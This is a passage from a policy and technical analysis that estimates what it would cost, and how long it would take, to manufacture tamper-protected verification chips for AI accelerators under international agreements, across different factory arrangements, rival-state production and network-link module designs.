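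At an assumed $1.15 per euro, €62.50 is about $72. If the states borrowed the money at 5% and repaid it in equal installments over the ten years, the figure would rise to €81, or $93. At full capacity, the factory could make 1.1 billion guarantee processors a year and construction would cost only €0.91 per chip, so nearly all of the €62.50 pays for idle machines.

The idle factory would also need staff, filtered air and maintenance. ESMC expects to employ about 2,000 people, who would cost $200 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each. Doubling that to cover power, materials and repairs gives $400 million a year, or $25 per module. A factory running at 1.5% of capacity could probably manage with fewer people, but it would still need specialists for every type of machine.

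At 100,000 modules a year, construction alone would cost €10,000 ($11,500) per module, about a quarter of the price of a B300.

States could build a smaller factory, but its cost would not fall in proportion to its output, because even a small line needs at least one of each kind of machine. They could also sell the spare capacity, but the verification chip would then share a factory with commercial products again, and the states would have to close off part of the building or take turns with other customers.

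### Converting an older factory

Used factories cost much less. In 2021 Texas Instruments agreed to buy a 300 mm factory in Lehi, Utah, from Micron for $900 million. In 2019 GlobalFoundries agreed to sell one in East Fishkill, New York, for $430 million. It was one of the IBM factories that had served the Trusted Foundry program.

If the states pay $900 million for a factory and another $600 million to refit and secure it, the $1.5 billion comes to $9.38 per module over ten years at the reference volume. Running costs add $12.50 per module if they are half those of the large factory. The refit is the most uncertain cost, because older factories may lack machines for 28 nm. Even after the purchase, inspectors would have to check that the equipment, its software and any spare parts are safe before locking the settings.

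States can also pay to upgrade a private factory. In 2019 the US Department of Defense agreed to invest up to $170 million in SkyWater's Minnesota plant, mainly for a 90 nm process to make radiation-hardened chips. SkyWater kept the plant and continued to serve commercial customers. Spread over ten years of production at the reference volume, the same investment would add only about $1 per module, but the states would have less control than if they owned the line.

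### Reserving time in a shared factory

Each wafer spends about three months in the factory and returns to the same types of machine many times, so a few reserved shifts would not be enough to make a chip. The states could instead send a year's 7,000 wafers through as one batch, which would take up about five days of the factory's capacity, but observers would have to follow it for three months. Four smaller batches would reduce the risk that one mistake ruins a year's supply, but observers would then have to be in the factory for most of the year.

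Before each batch, the factory would have to clear other customers' wafers from the machines, and inspectors would check the masks and settings. Suppose the factory loses the equivalent of ten days' output a year this way. At $4,000 per wafer, a factory making 40,000 a month earns about $5.3 million a day, so the states would owe it $53 million, or $3.29 per module. Other customers may also object to foreign observers near their designs. An earlier $275 million IBM contract similarly aimed to make classified chips "within an open commercial environment", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IBM to provide trusted and secure integrated circuit manufacturing to U.S. military*.

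The next table combines these estimates. As in the earlier calculations, it charges the $20 million for design and masks to the first year's chips.

| Cost per module | New large factory | Converted older factory | Reserved time in a shared factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and equipment, over ten years | $71.88 | $9.38 | none |
| Running costs or wafer purchases | $25.00 | $12.50 | $1.75 |
| Lost output | none | none | $3.29 |
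| Probing, sawing, packaging, test and logistics | $1.55 | $1.55 | $1.55 |
| Design and masks | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Oversight | $4.69 | $4.69 | $4.69 |
| **Total at 16 million a year** | **$104** | **$29** | **$13** |
| Total at 100,000 a year | $16,100 | $4,100 | $1,160 |
| Modules a year needed to stay under $400 | 4.1 million | 1.0 million | 0.3 million |

At the reference volume, even a new factory would cost only about a quarter of the $400 limit per module for a B300, but nearly all of the $100–130 limit for an H20. A design that needs fewer modules would weaken the case for a new factory. In the low case of 3.1 million modules a year, each module would cost about $520 with a new factory, $140 with a converted one and $43 with a shared one. The total cost of monitoring might still fall, because each module could serve four accelerators.

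### Finishing the chip in a separate factory

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies compared five ways for the Pentagon to keep its access to trusted chips, including building a complete government factory and buying GlobalFoundries' factories. It recommended split fabrication, in which a commercial foundry makes the transistors and a secure government plant adds the wiring on top. With this approach, the government would avoid the cost of a full factory and could change foundries more easily.

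Split fabrication would suit a guarantee processor less well than a military chip. It protects military chips partly by keeping the complete circuit from the foundry, which makes targeted sabotage harder, but the guarantee processor's design would be public. Observers would also still have to watch the commercial foundry, because the doping changes that inspectors find hardest to detect happen while it is making the transistors.

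### Small-scale and maskless production

The Pentagon and Texas Instruments developed a flexible production line to make small chip factories economical. Each line was expected to cost about $30 million and make 50,000 chips a year. By 1995, none of the military organizations originally interested in the line planned to buy one, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. One repair depot found it cheaper to buy programmable chips at about $200 each. Making 16 million chips a year would take 320 such lines, costing $9.6 billion, almost as much as one large factory.

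Minimal Fab, a Japanese system, uses much smaller equipment still. Its machines are about 30 cm wide and process wafers 12.5 mm across, one at a time, without a conventional clean room. The design target is roughly one wafer a minute. Only two reference dies would fit on each wafer, so at 85% yield a line running continuously could make about 0.9 million working chips a year, and 18 lines could make 16 million. However, the smallest features it can make are around half a micrometer. At that size, the OpenTitan system, which fits in 7.28 mm² at 22 nm, would need hundreds of times the area, far more than the whole wafer. Minimal Fab might be useful for simple tamper sensors, but it could not make the guarantee processor.

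Electron-beam machines can draw much finer patterns on the wafer without masks, but they are slow. A research machine with a single beam can take many hours to draw one layer. Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company that went bankrupt in 2018, aimed for about one wafer an hour by using thousands of beams. At that speed, 7,000 wafers with 40 patterned layers each would need 280,000 machine-hours, or about 35 machines running 8,000 hours a year. At an assumed $20 million each, the machines would cost $700 million, compared with $2 million for the mask set they would replace.

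Electron beams could print a slightly different pattern on every chip, for example to give each one a unique identity. But a saboteur could also change the data file to alter one chip and leave the rest untouched, and inspectors would have no mask to check afterwards. Maskless printing is therefore better suited to prototypes than to a chip that should be identical everywhere.

### Time from decision to first output

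| Arrangement | Precedent | Time to first output |
|---|---|---|
| New factory | NSA plant, authorized in 1983 and fully operational in January 1991 | about 8 years |
| New factory | ESMC, announced in August 2023, with production planned by the end of 2027 | about 4 years |
| Converted factory | Texas Instruments in Lehi, agreed in June 2021, with production from December 2022 | about 1.5 years |
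| Shared factory | Trusted Foundry, started in 2004, with production wafers in fiscal year 2006 | about 2 years |

The first three years of the NSA's project passed before construction began, in January 1986 according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's performance assessment of major facility systems to support semiconductor manufacturing*. Securing an existing factory can take longer than planned. The Pentagon intended to begin the changes in fiscal year 2006 that were needed to clear IBM's East Fishkill plant, but did not finish them until 2009. A verification line could take even longer, because rival governments would have to approve each step.

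Some of this delay would overlap with the chip's own development. OpenTitan took four years to reach tape-out, about as long as ESMC expects its factory to take. If engineers reused OpenTitan's finished blocks and completed the guarantee processor in two years, waiting for a new factory would delay the chip by another two. At the 26 million accelerators forecast for 2027, each year of waiting would add 26 million modules to the retrofit.

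States could avoid waiting for a converted factory by starting production in a shared one and moving later. If the converted factory used a different process, engineers and inspectors would have to repeat much of their work, as they would after a pilot on a different node.

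## Separate production in rival states

Rival states could each make their own guarantee processors instead of watching one factory together. At 16 million modules a year, this would add between $0.31 and $9.10 to the cost of each module, depending on how much of the design the states share and how many chips go into a module. In a pilot of 10,000 modules, it would add at least $500 per module, because the cost of repeating one-off work would be spread over very few chips.

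### What the states would pay for twice

The states could manufacture the same layout in two factories (a shared layout). They could lay out the same logic separately for each factory's process (shared logic). Or two teams could design different chips that meet the same specification (separate designs).

The next table splits the $20 million one-off cost assumed earlier into four parts. The split is also an assumption.

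| | Shared layout | Shared logic | Separate designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and simulation, $10 million | once | once | twice |
| Layout, with memory and analog blocks for one process, $5 million | once | twice | twice |
| Test development, qualification and certification, $3 million | twice | twice | twice |
| Masks, $2 million | twice | twice | twice |
| **Total** | **$25 million** | **$30 million** | **$40 million** |

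With a shared layout, a saboteur would have to corrupt both factories to affect every chip. Inspectors could also compare images of the two factories' chips, because the wiring should be the same. But a back door in the layout would appear in both. Sharing only the logic, with separate layouts, also protects against changes made during layout, such as changes to the memory blocks that a foundry supplies. Only separate designs protect against a back door in the logic itself, and they are the hardest to keep compatible.

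### Why one foundry cannot print another's layout

A chip's layout is a set of shapes drawn to one foundry's rules. Two foundries' 28 nm processes differ in the spacing they allow between wires, the number of metal layers and the speed of the transistors. Designers also build the chip from ready-made logic gates and memory blocks that fit one process, usually under a license that forbids using them elsewhere. If a second foundry printed the shapes unchanged, some would break its rules, and others would print correctly but carry signals too early or too late.

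Engineers can instead feed the logic description and the second foundry's gates into layout software, then check timing and power again. In *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide* (Smith, 2026), Dai, a Qualcomm vice president, calls this work labor-intensive and says it needs its own budget. Companies often give it to cheaper teams in other countries, but Dai says this tends not to save much time or labor.

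A guarantee processor's tamper sensors, clock and random number generator all contain analog circuits, which are harder to move between factories than digital ones. EE Times' *Does the analog foundry model hold water?* (2008) says that digital chips can in theory be moved, but that analog parts generally need the process recalibrated from scratch. Software may have made this easier. Synopsys' *How Credo Semiconductor is Using AI to Accelerate Analog Design Migrations* describes moving one oscillator from 5 nm to 7 nm in a few hours instead of several weeks. However, Synopsys sells the software, and a single oscillator is a small part of a chip.

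A shared layout works if the factories run the same process. IBM, Chartered and Samsung used a common process at 90, 65 and 45 nm, and according to IBM, customers could get "nearly identical chips" from any of the three. IBM and Chartered began developing the process together in 2002, and Samsung joined in 2004. Doe and Montgomery (2005) wrote that the partners' most impressive accomplishment might be still being happy with each other. Rival states would have to share manufacturing recipes just as closely, which export controls and trade secrecy make unlikely. TSMC makes 28 nm chips in both Taiwan and Nanjing, but using those two lines would leave one company in control of both. It would be more realistic for rivals to share the logic and use separate designs.

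### Several makers' chips in one module

If rival states each make their own chips, they still have to agree on whose chip goes into which data center. Operators and inspectors would each want the chip made by their own state, and a module could contain both.

Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two chips that implement the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A back door in one chip cannot change the output unless the other chip makes the same change. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the module if they believe the blocs are not colluding.

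Petrie and Aarne also describe a module with three processors from different manufacturers. All three run the same instructions, and if one produces a different output, the module uses the output of the other two. The Boeing 777's flight computer uses a similar majority vote among three processors, as Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) note in *A Touch of Evil*.

Voting works only if the three makers are independent. A bloc that made two of the three chips would win every vote, so the third chip has to come from a maker that neither rival bloc controls. That maker would decide every dispute between the other two.

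Suppose each chip independently has a 10% chance of containing a back door, and that chips with back doors can work together. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but it illustrates how the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can certify falsely | Chance that an attacker can block the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% |
| Two chips that must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Three chips that must all agree | 0.1% | 27% |
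| Three chips, two-of-three vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring agreement gives the best protection against false certificates but makes sabotage easier. In a crisis, one bloc could signal its chips to disagree and shut down the other bloc's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne warn in a footnote that using several makers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the accelerator. With voting, a chip couldn't do this just by disagreeing, but it could still jam the wires it shares with the others. A safer module would record disagreements and leave the accelerator running, so sabotage would lead to an inspection instead of an outage.

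### Comparing the outputs without a trusted referee

The circuit that compares the outputs also has to be trustworthy. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure that both blocs trust, perhaps made of several nested casings from different blocs. If the module only has to provide evidence, it may not need this circuit, because each chip could sign its own record and each state could check the signature from the chip it trusts.

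However, separate signatures create another way to leak data. Many signature methods include a random number, which a malicious chip could replace with stolen information. The states could avoid this by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

The chips could also produce one signature together. Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart-card chips, divided into groups. Each chip in a group holds a share of a secret key, and in the strictest setting all of them must take part in signing. An attacker who controls all but one still cannot reconstruct the key. The controller that passes messages between the chips does not have to be trustworthy.

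Signing took about half a second in groups of up to ten chips, regardless of how many took part, which is fast enough for a module that signs a log every few seconds. Forty groups of three chips could together produce 77 signatures a second. The cost rises in proportion to the number of chips, but if the makers are independent, the chance that every chip is compromised falls exponentially.

This method protects the key but not the information that the chips inspect. Chips that check the same log or network traffic must all be able to read it, so each extra maker is another possible source of leaks. Designers would have to limit what the chips can send out, including by radio or through changes in power use.

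### The cost of two or three chips per module

Modules with three chips each would need 48 million chips. Making them would take about 21,000 wafers a year, or 7,000 from each maker. Three mask sets cost $6 million, or 38 cents per module. The next table is based on separate designs and includes all one-off costs in the first year.

| | One design, one chip per module | Two designs, one chip per module | Two designs, two chips per module | Three designs, three chips per module |
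|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per year | 16 million | 16 million | 32 million | 48 million |
| Wafers per year | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 | 21,000 |
| One-off costs | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| One-off costs per module | $1.25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| Making the chips, per module | $3.30 | $3.30 | $6.60 | $9.90 |
| **Total per module** | **$4.55** | **$5.80** | **$9.10** | **$13.65** |

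Even three chips would cost about 0.03% of the price of a B300. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that AI developers would tolerate an overhead of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. They give an example in which redundancy raises the overhead from 5% to 10%. Extra chips alone would add far less, though duplicate enclosures might add that much.

A module with two chips would also cost less than the $13 estimated for a chip made under joint watch in reserved factory time. Each state would still have to guard its own line. Guarding both lines would add $1.25 per module, at the $10 million a year assumed earlier for cameras and access controls.

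The $5.80 option, with one chip per module, assumes that each state supplies only the modules it will rely on. If one bloc made the modules for the 2.1 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects from Chinese vendors in 2026, and the other made those for the remaining 13.9 million, each module would cost $12.72 in the smaller batch and $4.74 in the larger one.

It is harder to decide whose chips each state's data centers should use. If each state supplies its own data centers, inspectors have to trust chips made by the state they are inspecting, but if each supplies its rival's, operators have to trust the rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie think such an exchange could work for enclosures but probably not for guarantee processors, because one bloc could use deliberate flaws to restrict the other's accelerators. Such an exchange is more promising if operators can check everything the device sends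 out, as with Cankaya's network tap.

### How extra chips affect failures

Putting two chips that must agree in each module would nearly double failures. At a failure rate of 2% a year per chip, a fleet of 34 million modules would have about 1.35 million failures a year, up from the 680,000 calculated earlier.

With two-of-three voting, only about 40,000 modules would lose two chips in a year. But about 2 million would lose at least one, and technicians would have to replace those before a second chip failed. These figures assume that chips fail independently, but overheating, a power fault or a false tamper alarm could disable all three chips in a module at once.

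Working chips could also disagree because their designers interpreted the specification differently. If each module produced one false disagreement every ten years, the fleet would have about 9,300 a day. If each disagreement locked an accelerator, operators would soon demand the modules' removal. Separate designs would therefore need much more compatibility testing than two copies of the same logic.

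### China's equivalent of the trusted platform module

China and its rivals already use different versions of one kind of security chip. Most PCs and servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), which follows an international standard. According to Ye's *How a banned encryption chip is stopping China from running Windows 11*, China banned foreign TPM chips in 1999 over national security concerns and adopted its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

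Certification is one cost that each bloc would impose separately. *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015) says that only products certified by the country's cryptography regulator could be sold or used there. The rule covered products whose core function is encryption or related protection, including TPM and smart-card chips. A verification agreement would need either an exemption from such rules or two rounds of certification.

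The two kinds of module were not interchangeable at first. When Microsoft released Windows 11, many Chinese users could not install it because it required a TPM that met the international standard. China has since moved its standard closer to the international one. A revised version refers to the international standard for its data structures and functional interface, and adds requirements for SM2, a Chinese signature and encryption method. Similarly, guarantee processors from the two blocs would have to support the same signature methods, or each bloc's processors could use their own method and inspectors would have to be able to check both.

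Server makers already use plug-in cards to handle national differences in security chips. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* says that one server's built-in TPM is not supported in mainland China, but that customers there can install a TCM card or a TPM card from NationZ, a Chinese chipmaker. Lenovo warns that a wrong setting can make the system board unusable. Installing a national version of a security chip is routine, but this does not show that rivals would trust each other's chips, since each side uses its own.

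### Second sources for IBM and the US military

Chip buyers once demanded a second manufacturer, called a second source, because factories often had production problems. When IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for its first PC in 1981, it made Intel license the design to other companies, including AMD (Halfhill, 2009, *How Intel Got Big*). The US military made similar demands of its suppliers. The second manufacturer paid royalties for a finished design, so it had little design work to do.

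The main cost to Intel was lost sales. It kept only 30% of the market for the 8088 and 65% for its successor, the 286. The next processor, the 386, cost more than $100 million to develop, and Intel refused to license it. AMD had to reverse-engineer the chip and shipped its version in 1991, six years after Intel's.

Slater (1992) reports in *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* that AMD's 386 had an excellent compatibility record and was in some respects better than Intel's. But it used Intel's microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor works, and Slater thought replacing this code would make compatibility harder to ensure. Guarantee processors that shared low-level code would also produce matching results more reliably, but they would share any back door in it.

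Licensing also caused disputes. An arbitrator awarded AMD $15 million, partly because Intel had delivered updates to the 286 late and in the wrong form. Slater estimated that the two companies spent far more than that on legal fees. Rival states could reduce the risk of similar disputes by exchanging complete design files and tests before the agreement took effect.

The US Air Force tried something closer to separate designs. Its 1980 standard for aircraft computers, MIL-STD-1750A, specified what a processor had to do but let manufacturers decide how, according to CPU Shack's *CPU of the Day*. Many companies made compatible processors, including Honeywell, Fairchild and McDonnell Douglas. The Air Force also planned a certification program to test individual instructions, such as jumps from one part of a program to another. A specification for guarantee processors would need similar tests,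 and both blocs would have to agree on what counts as passing.

### Whether both sides have enough factories

Both sides have far more mature-node capacity than they would need. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had capacity for about a million 200 mm wafers a month in late 2025, equal in area to about 440,000 wafers of 300 mm. One maker's 7,000 wafers would therefore use just over 0.1% of SMIC's yearly capacity.

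TrendForce forecast in 2023 that China's share of the world's mature-process chip capacity would grow from 29% in 2023 to 33% in 2027, while Taiwan's would fall from 49% to 42% (TechPowerUp, *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023*, 2023). China's share at 28 nm was expected to reach 31% by 2027 (Liang, *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*). The expansion includes several SMIC factories and one owned by Hua Hong, another large Chinese foundry.

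On the American side, GlobalFoundries makes 7,000 wafers in about a day. Its factory in Malta, New York, would be an option if the United States wanted production on its own territory. Capacity in allied countries is also growing. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce expects foundry capacity to rise by about 6.3% a year in Europe and 10% in Japan.

Finding a neutral maker for a third chip would be harder. Chinese officials might see Taiwanese, Japanese and European foundries as part of the American bloc. Singapore has suitable factories, but American and Taiwanese companies run several of them.

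Both blocs have little spare foundry capacity. IDC expected Chinese foundries to run at more than 90% of capacity, according to figures reported by SemiMedia. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) says TSMC is reducing its mature-node capacity and some customers are moving orders to China. Higher wafer prices would add little to the cost, since a 10% rise on a $4,000 wafer would add about 17 cents per chip, or 52 cents per three-chip module.

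### Export controls and tariffs

Export controls are more likely to limit new Chinese factories than existing ones. In an older analysis in TelecomLead's *Chinese foundries to grow share in 12-inch wafer production capacity*, TrendForce identified access to lithography machines as the main obstacle to expansion at 40 nm and 28 nm, and expected the controls to affect SMIC and Nexchip first. Guarantee processors would not require new factories, but Chinese production lines still need foreign spare parts, and many Chinese designers use American layout software. The United States restricted sales of that software to China for several weeks in 2025. An agreement would need to protect China's access to both the parts and the software.

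Tariffs would add to the cost if Chinese chips went into modules for American data centers. The US charges a 50% duty on TPM modules imported from China, according to *TPM 2.0 Security Module from China*, a page from Wove's tariff lookup service. At that rate, the duty on a $4.55 chip would be $2.28. Governments could exempt the chips, and if the US government bought them, most of the duty would return to it as revenue.

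A module that needs one chip from each bloc also lets either bloc stop production everywhere, because each chip would have a single source. The Pentagon's trusted-supplier strategy addressed tampering and leaks but not the risk of relying on a single source, as Mak told Congress. The states could protect themselves with a stockpile. A year's supply from both blocs, or 32 million chips, would cost about $106 million to make.

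### Extra cost per module at different volumes

The next table shows how much each arrangement would add to the cost of a module with a single chip from one foundry. Such a module costs $2,003 if 10,000 are made, $23.30 if a million are made and $4.55 if 16 million are made. There are two production lines for modules with one or two chips and three for modules with three.

| Chips per module | What the makers share | 10,000 modules | 1 million modules | 16 million modules |
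|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Layout | $500 | $5.00 | $0.31 |
| One | Logic | $1,000 | $10.00 | $0.63 |
| One | Specification only | $2,000 | $20.00 | $1.25 |
| Two | Layout | $503 | $8.30 | $3.61 |
| Two | Logic | $1,003 | $13.30 | $3.93 |
| Two | Specification only | $2,003 | $23.30 | $4.55 |
| Three | Layout | $1,007 | $16.60 | $7.23 |
| Three | Logic | $2,007 | $26.60 | $7.85 |
| Three | Specification only | $4,007 | $46.60 | $9.10 |

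For a pilot of 10,000 modules, the cost in every row of the table exceeds the $400 limit for a B300. The states could instead put an existing security chip (a TPM) from each bloc into the pilot modules. This would be a cheap way to learn how often chips from two makers give different results, although TPMs could not run all of a guarantee processor's software.

At a million modules, three separate designs would bring the total to about $70 per module. That is within the $100–130 limit for an H20 but leaves only $30–60 for the enclosure and installation. At 16 million modules, sharing logic instead of only a specification would save the states only 62 cents per two-chip module, so they could choose between the two based on security and compatibility.

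Delay could matter more than either. The two teams can work in parallel, but a module that needs both chips has to wait for the slower team. At the shipment rate forecast for 2027, each month of delay would add about 2.2 million modules to the retrofit.

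## A larger module on the network link, inside a tamper-protected case

The full flexHEG design of Petrie and Aarne puts a guarantee processor on the accelerator's network link and seals the processor and accelerator inside a tamper-protected case. If 16 million were made each year, the module might cost about $300 per accelerator, or 0.75% of the price of a B300. Silicon would make up about a sixth of the module's cost. Supply would be a bigger problem than cost, because the chip needs an advanced manufacturing process that rival states would not both have easy access to.

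### What the module does on the network link

A network card connects each accelerator to the rest of the data center. A flexHEG module could replace this card. Petrie and Aarne favor this location because all traffic to other servers passes through the card, and because data centers can already swap one maker's card for another's.

Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates a temporary key and sends it only to the approved receivers. The module then encrypts all outgoing data on the link, so other accelerators cannot read it. This would let the parties to an agreement limit how many accelerators work together.

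The modules can also count the computation behind a result. Each message carries a log of how many operations every contributing accelerator has performed. The receiving module merges this with its own log and keeps the higher figure for each accelerator, which avoids double counting. For a million accelerators, the log is about 30 MB, which an 800 Gb/s link can carry in 0.3 milliseconds.

The module can also read the accelerator's memory and repeat some of its calculations. Petrie and Aarne count 192 compute units on a Blackwell chip, so a guarantee processor as fast as one unit could repeat about one operation in 192. They estimate that an accelerator runs roughly ten large operations a second. If an operator falsely declared every one, the module would have a 99% chance of repeating at least one within 882 operations, or about a minute and a half.

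This works only if the module receives the accelerator's real memory contents, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might feed it false data. Much of the traffic inside a server or rack also never crosses the network link. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbors over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, while an 800 Gb/s network link carries only 100 gigabytes a second.

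### Why the chip needs an advanced node

Encryption alone would not require a new manufacturing process. A typical hardware engine encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle, so at 1 GHz it handles 128 Gb/s. Seven engines could encrypt 800 Gb/s in one direction, and 13 could encrypt 1,600 Gb/s. On a slower 28 nm chip, designers could add more engines.

Checking calculations takes more silicon. A Blackwell accelerator has 208 billion transistors, or about 1.1 billion for each of 192 compute units. Nvidia's largest 28 nm GPU has 8 billion transistors in 601 mm², so one unit's share would need about 81 mm² at that density. A 28 nm unit would also run at about half the speed, so matching one Blackwell unit would take about 160 mm², more than six times the area of the whole reference chip. The B300 actually has 160 units, so each unit's share is a fifth larger. A 28 nm chip of this size is possible, but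 it would use much more power.

The link is the hardest part to build on an old process. An 800 Gb/s connection usually uses eight lanes at 100 Gb/s or four at 200 Gb/s. Engineers have demonstrated lanes this fast on older processes, but most commercial designs use 16 nm or newer. With 25 Gb/s lanes, which are common on older chips, the module would need 32 lanes in each direction and extra chips to convert the signals. Engineers would also have to redesign the module every few years as network speeds rise.

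### What a 7 nm or 5 nm chip would cost

The estimate below assumes a die of 200 mm², eight times the area of the reference chip. The formula used earlier gives 306 dies per wafer, of which 245 work at an assumed yield of 80%.

HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives estimates of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer in 2018 and $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer in 2020. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calculated $9,346 for 7 nm and $16,988 for 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports a more recent rumor that wafers in the 5 nm family cost about $15,000.

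TrendForce reported single-digit percentage increases in wafer prices for 2026 at both nodes. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports plans for another 5–10% on advanced nodes in 2027. Customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips would pay a further 10–15%. Planning figures of $12,000 for a 7 nm wafer and $20,000 for a 5 nm wafer allow for most of these increases.

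One-off costs are also higher than for the reference chip. According to SemiAnalysis, a mask set costs more than $10 million at 7 nm and nearly $40 million at 3 nm. Start-ups it has worked with spent $50–75 million on a complete 7 nm chip, including software. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a three-year, $30 million program to develop flexHEG into a mature prototype, which would leave the production version to industry. The table uses total one-off costs of $100 million at 7 nm and $150 million at 5 nm, to allow for security testing and replacement masks.

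| | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Silicon per working chip | $49 | $82 |
| Packaging and testing (assumed) | $20 | $20 |
| One-off costs | $100 million | $150 million |
| **Total per chip, 16 million a year** | **$75** | **$111** |
| Total per chip, 1 million | $169 | $252 |
| Total per chip, 10,000 | $10,069 | $15,102 |

At the reference volume, the 7 nm chip costs about 17 times as much as the $4.55 reference chip. The 5 nm column is pessimistic because it assumes the same die size, although the circuits would take up less area at 5 nm. In CSET's model, a large chip costs almost the same at 7 nm ($233) and 5 nm ($238), because the more expensive 5 nm wafer holds more chips.

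The module also needs a circuit board, connectors, power supply parts and memory. Petrie and Aarne want it to store months of logs. They estimate 10 kilobytes a second, so three months of logs would fill 78 gigabytes. Allowing $100 for the board and everything on it except the main chip brings the electronics to about $175.

### Comparison with existing network cards

Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network card runs at the same speed. Nvidia's manual lists models with encryption hardware and secure boot, which stops the card from running unauthorized firmware. SHI's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 C8180L* gives a list price of $2,768. Central Computer's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 C8180 HHHL SuperNIC* lists a similar card at $2,520, and Ballicom's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 C8180* lists a price of £1,619 before tax, or about $2,150.

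These prices are 12–16 times the $175 estimate. Much of the difference is profit for Nvidia and its resellers, but the estimate may also be too low. Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of its revenue as gross profit. If this card has the same margin, one sold for $2,150 would cost about $540 to supply. Using $540 instead of $175 for the electronics would raise the cost of the finished module from $300 to about $665, or 1.7% of the price of a B300.

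Data centers already buy network cards for their accelerators. In a new server, a module that replaced the card would save the buyer up to about $2,000, which could cover the module's entire cost. A retrofit would not bring this saving, because the owner has already paid for the old card. Large cloud companies would also have to adapt their own network software and encryption, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be costly.

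### Whether both rivals could make it

Sixteen million of these chips would need about 65,000 wafers a year, or 5,400 a month. That is nine times as many wafers as the reference chip would need, and they would have to come from much busier factories.

At 5 nm, the modules would compete with accelerators for wafers. A wafer holds enough dies for at most 32 Blackwell accelerators, which sell for about $1.3 million in total. The same wafer would yield chips for 245 modules and earn the foundry $20,000. If wafers were the only bottleneck, making 16 million modules could mean up to 2 million fewer accelerators a year. But shortages of memory and packaging often limit production first. Newer accelerators also use 3 nm, where they have pushed TSMC's capacity to its limit, according to the technology site Beebom.

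A 7 nm chip would avoid most of this competition, but TSMC is moving equipment and staff away from that node too. TrendForce reported in 2025 that 6 nm and 7 nm output had fallen and that less well-connected customers might face shortages from 2026. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) says some TSMC customers may have to pay in advance. Production in the United States would be even harder, since TSMC's Arizona capacity is sold out through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

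SMIC makes 7 nm chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Outside estimates put its advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month, and Huawei's phones and accelerators already use much of it. If SMIC's yield on a 200 mm² die were 37%, or 113 working chips per wafer, modules for the 2.1 million accelerators expected from Chinese vendors in 2026 would take about 1,600 wafers a month, which looks feasible. If every module in the world needed a Chinese chip as well as an American one, SMIC would have to supply 11,800 wafers a month at the same yield, and would probably have to give up a large part of its accelerator production.

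Producing the large chip separately is therefore affordable but slow to arrange. A second design would add only $6.25 per module in one-off costs, but each government would have to reserve scarce capacity for a device that limits its own AI industry. For a smaller chip, by contrast, both blocs have plenty of mature-node capacity.

### A small checker beside an ordinary network chip

Petrie and Aarne mention an easier version, in which the guarantee processor reads data from a buffer on the network card and leaves the encryption to other hardware. A 28 nm chip like the reference chip could do this. At 8 Gb/s, it would read 1% of the traffic on an 800 Gb/s link.

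Reading only a small sample of packets is not a serious weakness. If an operator sent 1,000 forbidden packets, a random 1% sample would almost certainly include at least one. The small chip could also repeat far fewer calculations than the full design. If designers gave a fifth of its area to arithmetic, it could repeat about one accelerator operation in 6,200. It would then need about 48 minutes, instead of a minute and a half, for a 99% chance of catching an operator whose declarations were all false. That may still be fast enough, because a large training run lasts for weeks.

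The weakness is the network chip, which could pass only harmless packets to the checker. Petrie and Aarne describe a partial defense in which the checkers at both ends of a link share a secret random sequence that determines which packets they authenticate. All packets carry something that looks like a signature, so the network chips cannot distinguish real signatures from fake ones. A network chip that altered many packets would soon be detected. But this method leaves the traffic unencrypted, and two compromised network chips could exchange extra packets that bypass both checkers. An optical splitter on the outgoing fiber, as in Cankaya's network tap, would expose those packets.

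The small checker would need about $35 of electronics, assuming a $30 board, and the full design would need $175. Using the small checker would save $2.2 billion a year at the reference volume. Both blocs could also make its chip. The full design is worth the extra money mainly if states want the module to block forbidden computation as well as report it, or if they cannot monitor the network another way.

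### What tamper protection costs

A tamper-responsive case usually erases the module's secret keys when it detects an intrusion. A common way to detect one is to wrap the electronics in a fine mesh of conductors and measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

IBM's cryptographic cards, which banks use to protect keys, are the precedent for a high-security module. They have the highest rating, level 4, under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and no public report that anyone had broken them. Researchers did extract keys from an older IBM card, but through a flaw in its software. Such cards generally cost thousands of dollars.

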